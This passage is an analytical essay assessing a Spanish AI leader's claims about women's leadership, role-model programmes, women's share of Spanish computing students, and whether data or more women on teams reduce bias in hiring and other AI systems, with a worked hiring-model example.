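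The English version of the essay then makes a much bigger claim, that recognising new leaders will "eliminate gender inequalities once and for all". In the Spanish original, *La generación que aprendió en analógico pero emprendió en digital*, Luis (2020) wrote only that recognising new women leaders "ayudará" ("will help") to do this, and the Portuguese edition uses the same verb. The claim that recognition is enough therefore comes partly from the translation, though Luis's "once and for all" is still ambitious.

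### Girls who met women scientists and engineers

Evidence from Spain suggests that role models help, at least with girls' career plans. In *Girls in STEM*, González-Pérez, Mateos de Cabo and Sáinz (2020) studied a programme in which women working in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) visited schools to talk about their jobs. Each group of pupils met three of the women. The researchers surveyed 304 girls aged 12 to 16, from 16 schools, a week before the visits and a month after. The girls rated statements such as "I am considering computing as a career for the future" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

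| Career | Average before | Average after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 2.50 | 3.82 | 1.32 |
| Mathematics | 2.28 | 3.37 | 1.09 |
| Physics | 2.50 | 3.52 | 1.02 |
| Computing | 2.45 | 3.09 | 0.64 |

Interest rose in all four fields, but least in computing, which is Luis's field. Even after the visits, average interest in each field was below 4, the middle of the scale. The girls also enjoyed mathematics more and had higher hopes of doing well in it. Their agreement that boys are better at mathematics fell from 1.76 to 1.31, so most of them had already rejected the idea before the visits.

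The study's weakness is that it had no control group. The foundation that ran the programme considered it unethical to assign children to role models at random, so the researchers could only compare the same girls before and after the visits. Some girls may have given higher marks because they knew what the visits were for, and a good month with a new mathematics teacher would also have raised the averages. The schools had also chosen to take part. A month is too short to find out whether a 12-year-old will still want to be an engineer at 18.

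González-Pérez and colleagues also found more interest in STEM careers among girls who came away thinking that the work needs teamwork, communication and social skills. That fits Luis's view of a leader as someone who develops a team. But the researchers grouped the girls by the girls' own impressions, and a girl who liked the speaker may have rated everything higher.

A French experiment that they cite provides stronger evidence, because Breda, Grenet and colleagues compared girls who met female role models with girls who didn't. Among the girls who were best at mathematics, meeting a role model raised enrolment in STEM programmes by half, from a baseline of 28%. The gap between the sexes in selective programmes shrank from 22 to 14 percentage points. This is good evidence that a role model can change what some girls choose to study, and that most of the gap remains even after a successful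 programme.

Neither study tested quite what Luis wrote about, which was how adult women come to see themselves as leaders.

### Women in Spanish computing

Women made up 14.3% of students on Spanish computing and information technology programmes in 2022, according to Souto-Romero, Arias-Oliva and colleagues (2024), in *Gender and Artificial Intelligence*. González-Pérez and colleagues give 12.0% for computer science a few years earlier, but the two figures come from different statistics, so the share may not have risen. In mathematics, women's share fell from 39.0% in 2015–16 to 36.6% in 2019–20. But women made up 66.4% of medical students, so the shortage of women in these fields isn't due to a lack of girls who are good at science.

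Among people already at work, Eurostat's surveys from the early 2020s count roughly one in five of Spain's information technology specialists as women.

These numbers show how far Spain is from ending the inequality, but they can't show that recognition has failed. A girl who was 12 when a woman engineer visited her school in 2019 was still at school in 2022, turned 18 in 2025, and may not graduate from university until about 2029.

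A better reason to doubt that recognition is enough is that it addresses only part of the problem. A programmer who has learned to see herself as a leader may apply for a promotion she would once have ignored, but her employer still decides whether she gets it and what it pays. González-Pérez and colleagues accept this. They cite research arguing that attracting more women into STEM doesn't guarantee they will stay, and they recommend that companies also run diversity programmes. Sáinz, one of the three researchers, told her university, UOC (2020), that even parents and teachers who notice their own gender biases lack strategies for dealing with them.

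In November 2021 the Spanish government tried to give women more recognition by publishing a guide to women role models in innovative business, *Mujeres Referentes del Emprendimiento Innovador en España*. The prime minister's foreword concedes that Spain is still far from full equality. A list of role models has the least effect where funding and decisions are concentrated. In March 2026 *Women Leading the Future*, from the government's business platform, Plataforma ONE, described steady progress for women in European technology, but less of it in those places.

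### A model that learns from past hires

Luis also mentions bias briefly in her essay, saying that people who start projects can use technology to obtain data, measure, and so make "less-biased decisions". Whether this is true depends on what the data contain.

Suppose a company has the files of 1,000 past applicants, 800 men and 200 women, and half of each group could do the job. The managers rejected everyone who couldn't. They hired 80% of the qualified men (320 of 400) but only 40% of the qualified women (40 of 100).

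An engineer now trains a model on these files to predict who the managers would hire. It gives a qualified man an 80% chance and a qualified woman a 40% chance. If the company interviews only the applicants whose chance is above 50%, it will interview all the qualified men and none of the qualified women, even though the managers had hired 40 of those women.

The usual accuracy test would hide the problem. The model's recommendations agree with the managers' decisions in 880 of the 1,000 cases, while a fair model that recommended all 500 qualified people would agree in only 860. The unfair model scores higher because the test treats the managers' decisions as the correct answers.

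Removing the applicants' sex from the files may not help, since a model can infer it from other details. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in the name of a club. Adding more women to the files wouldn't help either if the managers had treated them the same way. With 800 women instead of 200, the model would still learn the same 40% rate.

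A Spanish-language comic by Data Responsibly, which cites the Amazon case, adds that a hiring manager who keeps getting the same type of candidate from an AI tool will come to believe that suitable employees look like that. This is very close to Luis's complaint about the usual picture of a leader, except that here the picture comes from software.

But data can also expose the bias. If the company counts the model's mistakes separately for each sex, it will find that the model misses none of the qualified men and all of the qualified women. Teaching slides from the University of Navarra, *Algorithmic Fairness From ML to LLMs*, make a similar comparison for a bank deciding which customers in debt to offer refinancing. The company could then give every applicant the same skills test and train a new model on the scores. If the test is good, the new model will recommend 400 men and 100 women.

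So Luis is right about data that measure ability or let someone check decisions later, but wrong about data that only record what biased people decided. Records of decisions are much easier to get, because a company has years of hiring decisions on file but usually doesn't know how the people it rejected would have performed.

### Her work on responsible AI

In a 2023 piece for *Telos*, Sales asked six specialists about ethics. Luis named data collection and authorship rather than bias. Óscar Corcho called possible bias in models the main challenge and attributed it mostly to bias in their training data. He wanted better techniques for explaining a model's results, and regulation that gives people confidence without necessarily slowing progress. Jordi Torres, a professor in Barcelona, also warned that algorithms inherit bias from data.

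Her concern about permission doesn't address Corcho's point, because the model in the example would have been just as unfair if the company had asked all 1,000 applicants for consent to use their files.

However, Luis had already written about bias on 15 June 2023, five months before the *Telos* issue came out. In *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (Luis Mingueza, 2023), she wrote that developers need both a varied team and varied data to find and reduce biases. She also compared AI with cars, which gained seat belts, airbags and periodic inspections over the years, and suggested that audits could do for AI what inspections do for cars. The comparison is helpful but limited, because a car inspector knows how well brakes should work, while someone has to decide which errors an AI audit will count, and for which groups.

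She had already worked with auditors by then. On 3 February 2022, Sngular's *Responsible AI* (2022) announced an alliance with Eticas, a company that audits algorithms. Luis, then Sngular's AI lead, said their joint method would help clients comply with the law and move projects from a trial version into real use faster. This is a sales argument that doesn't mention women or bias.

Gemma Galdón, the founder of Eticas, explains the bias in an interview on the same page. Banks have historically had fewer women than men as customers because women were rarely the economic heads of their households, and an algorithm trained on those records rates women as riskier. Galdón says Eticas checks up to 20 points where bias or inefficiency can enter a system, from the choice of data to how people use the results. It then corrects the problems it finds with new rules or synthetic data, which consists of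 artificial records that fill gaps in the real data.

Sngular called the partners the first provider of ethical and trustworthy AI, but named no client and gave no results. Galdón defines an audit as a check by an independent outsider, but an auditor is less independent of the developer when the two sell projects together. The announcement shows that Luis took part in offering this service, but not that any client's system became fairer to women.

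Public bodies now do some of this work too. The University of Deusto reported in July 2026 that Spain's AI supervision agency had set up a "Women and AI" group with the Institute for Women, partly to help eliminate gender bias in AI systems.

### Would more women in AI teams reduce bias?

Luis's sentence from June 2023 mentions diverse teams and diverse data together, and many people assume that the first leads to the second. Souto-Romero and colleagues argue that it often does. They point to smartphones that fit men's hands better, and to car safety systems that engineers tested with dummies modelled on the average man. They cite a study that found women are 73% more likely to be seriously injured in a crash, and they blame this largely on mostly male design teams. A woman on the team might well have asked about the dummies, but they don't compare mixed teams with male ones, so their explanation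 is plausible but not demonstrated.

The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini is a better example. She noticed that face-detection software failed on her own dark-skinned face, and in 2018 she and Timnit Gebru published tests of three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs made mistakes on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini knew where to look because of her own experience, but she wasn't on the teams that built the programs, and it was her measurements that persuaded people.

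By contrast, a speaker quoted in the Argentine newspaper El Cronista, in *Inteligencia artificial: la baja participación de ingenieras provocará desigualdad*, says that the sex of the programmers doesn't matter, because AI will reproduce whatever discrimination already exists. The hiring example supports this, since a team of women who trained a model on those 1,000 files would get the same 40%.

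The most direct test I know of is an experiment, so it deserves more weight than the examples.

In *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had about 400 AI engineers write programs to predict people's mathematics performance, and gave some engineers better training data than others. Biased predictions came mostly from biased data. The researchers found no evidence that women wrote less biased programs than men.

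In the experiment, engineers from the same demographic group did tend to make similar errors, so averaging the predictions of different groups improved the results. This is an argument for mixed teams that doesn't depend on women writing fairer code. The engineers worked separately, so the experiment didn't test whether a woman in a meeting would have persuaded her colleagues to replace the data.

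Adding more women to AI teams would therefore probably not reduce bias much on its own. They could help if they noticed a problem that others had missed and had the authority to act on it, for example by discarding the old hiring files and paying for a skills test. Women have a good claim to these jobs whether or not they build fairer models, since nobody asks men to justify theirs that way.
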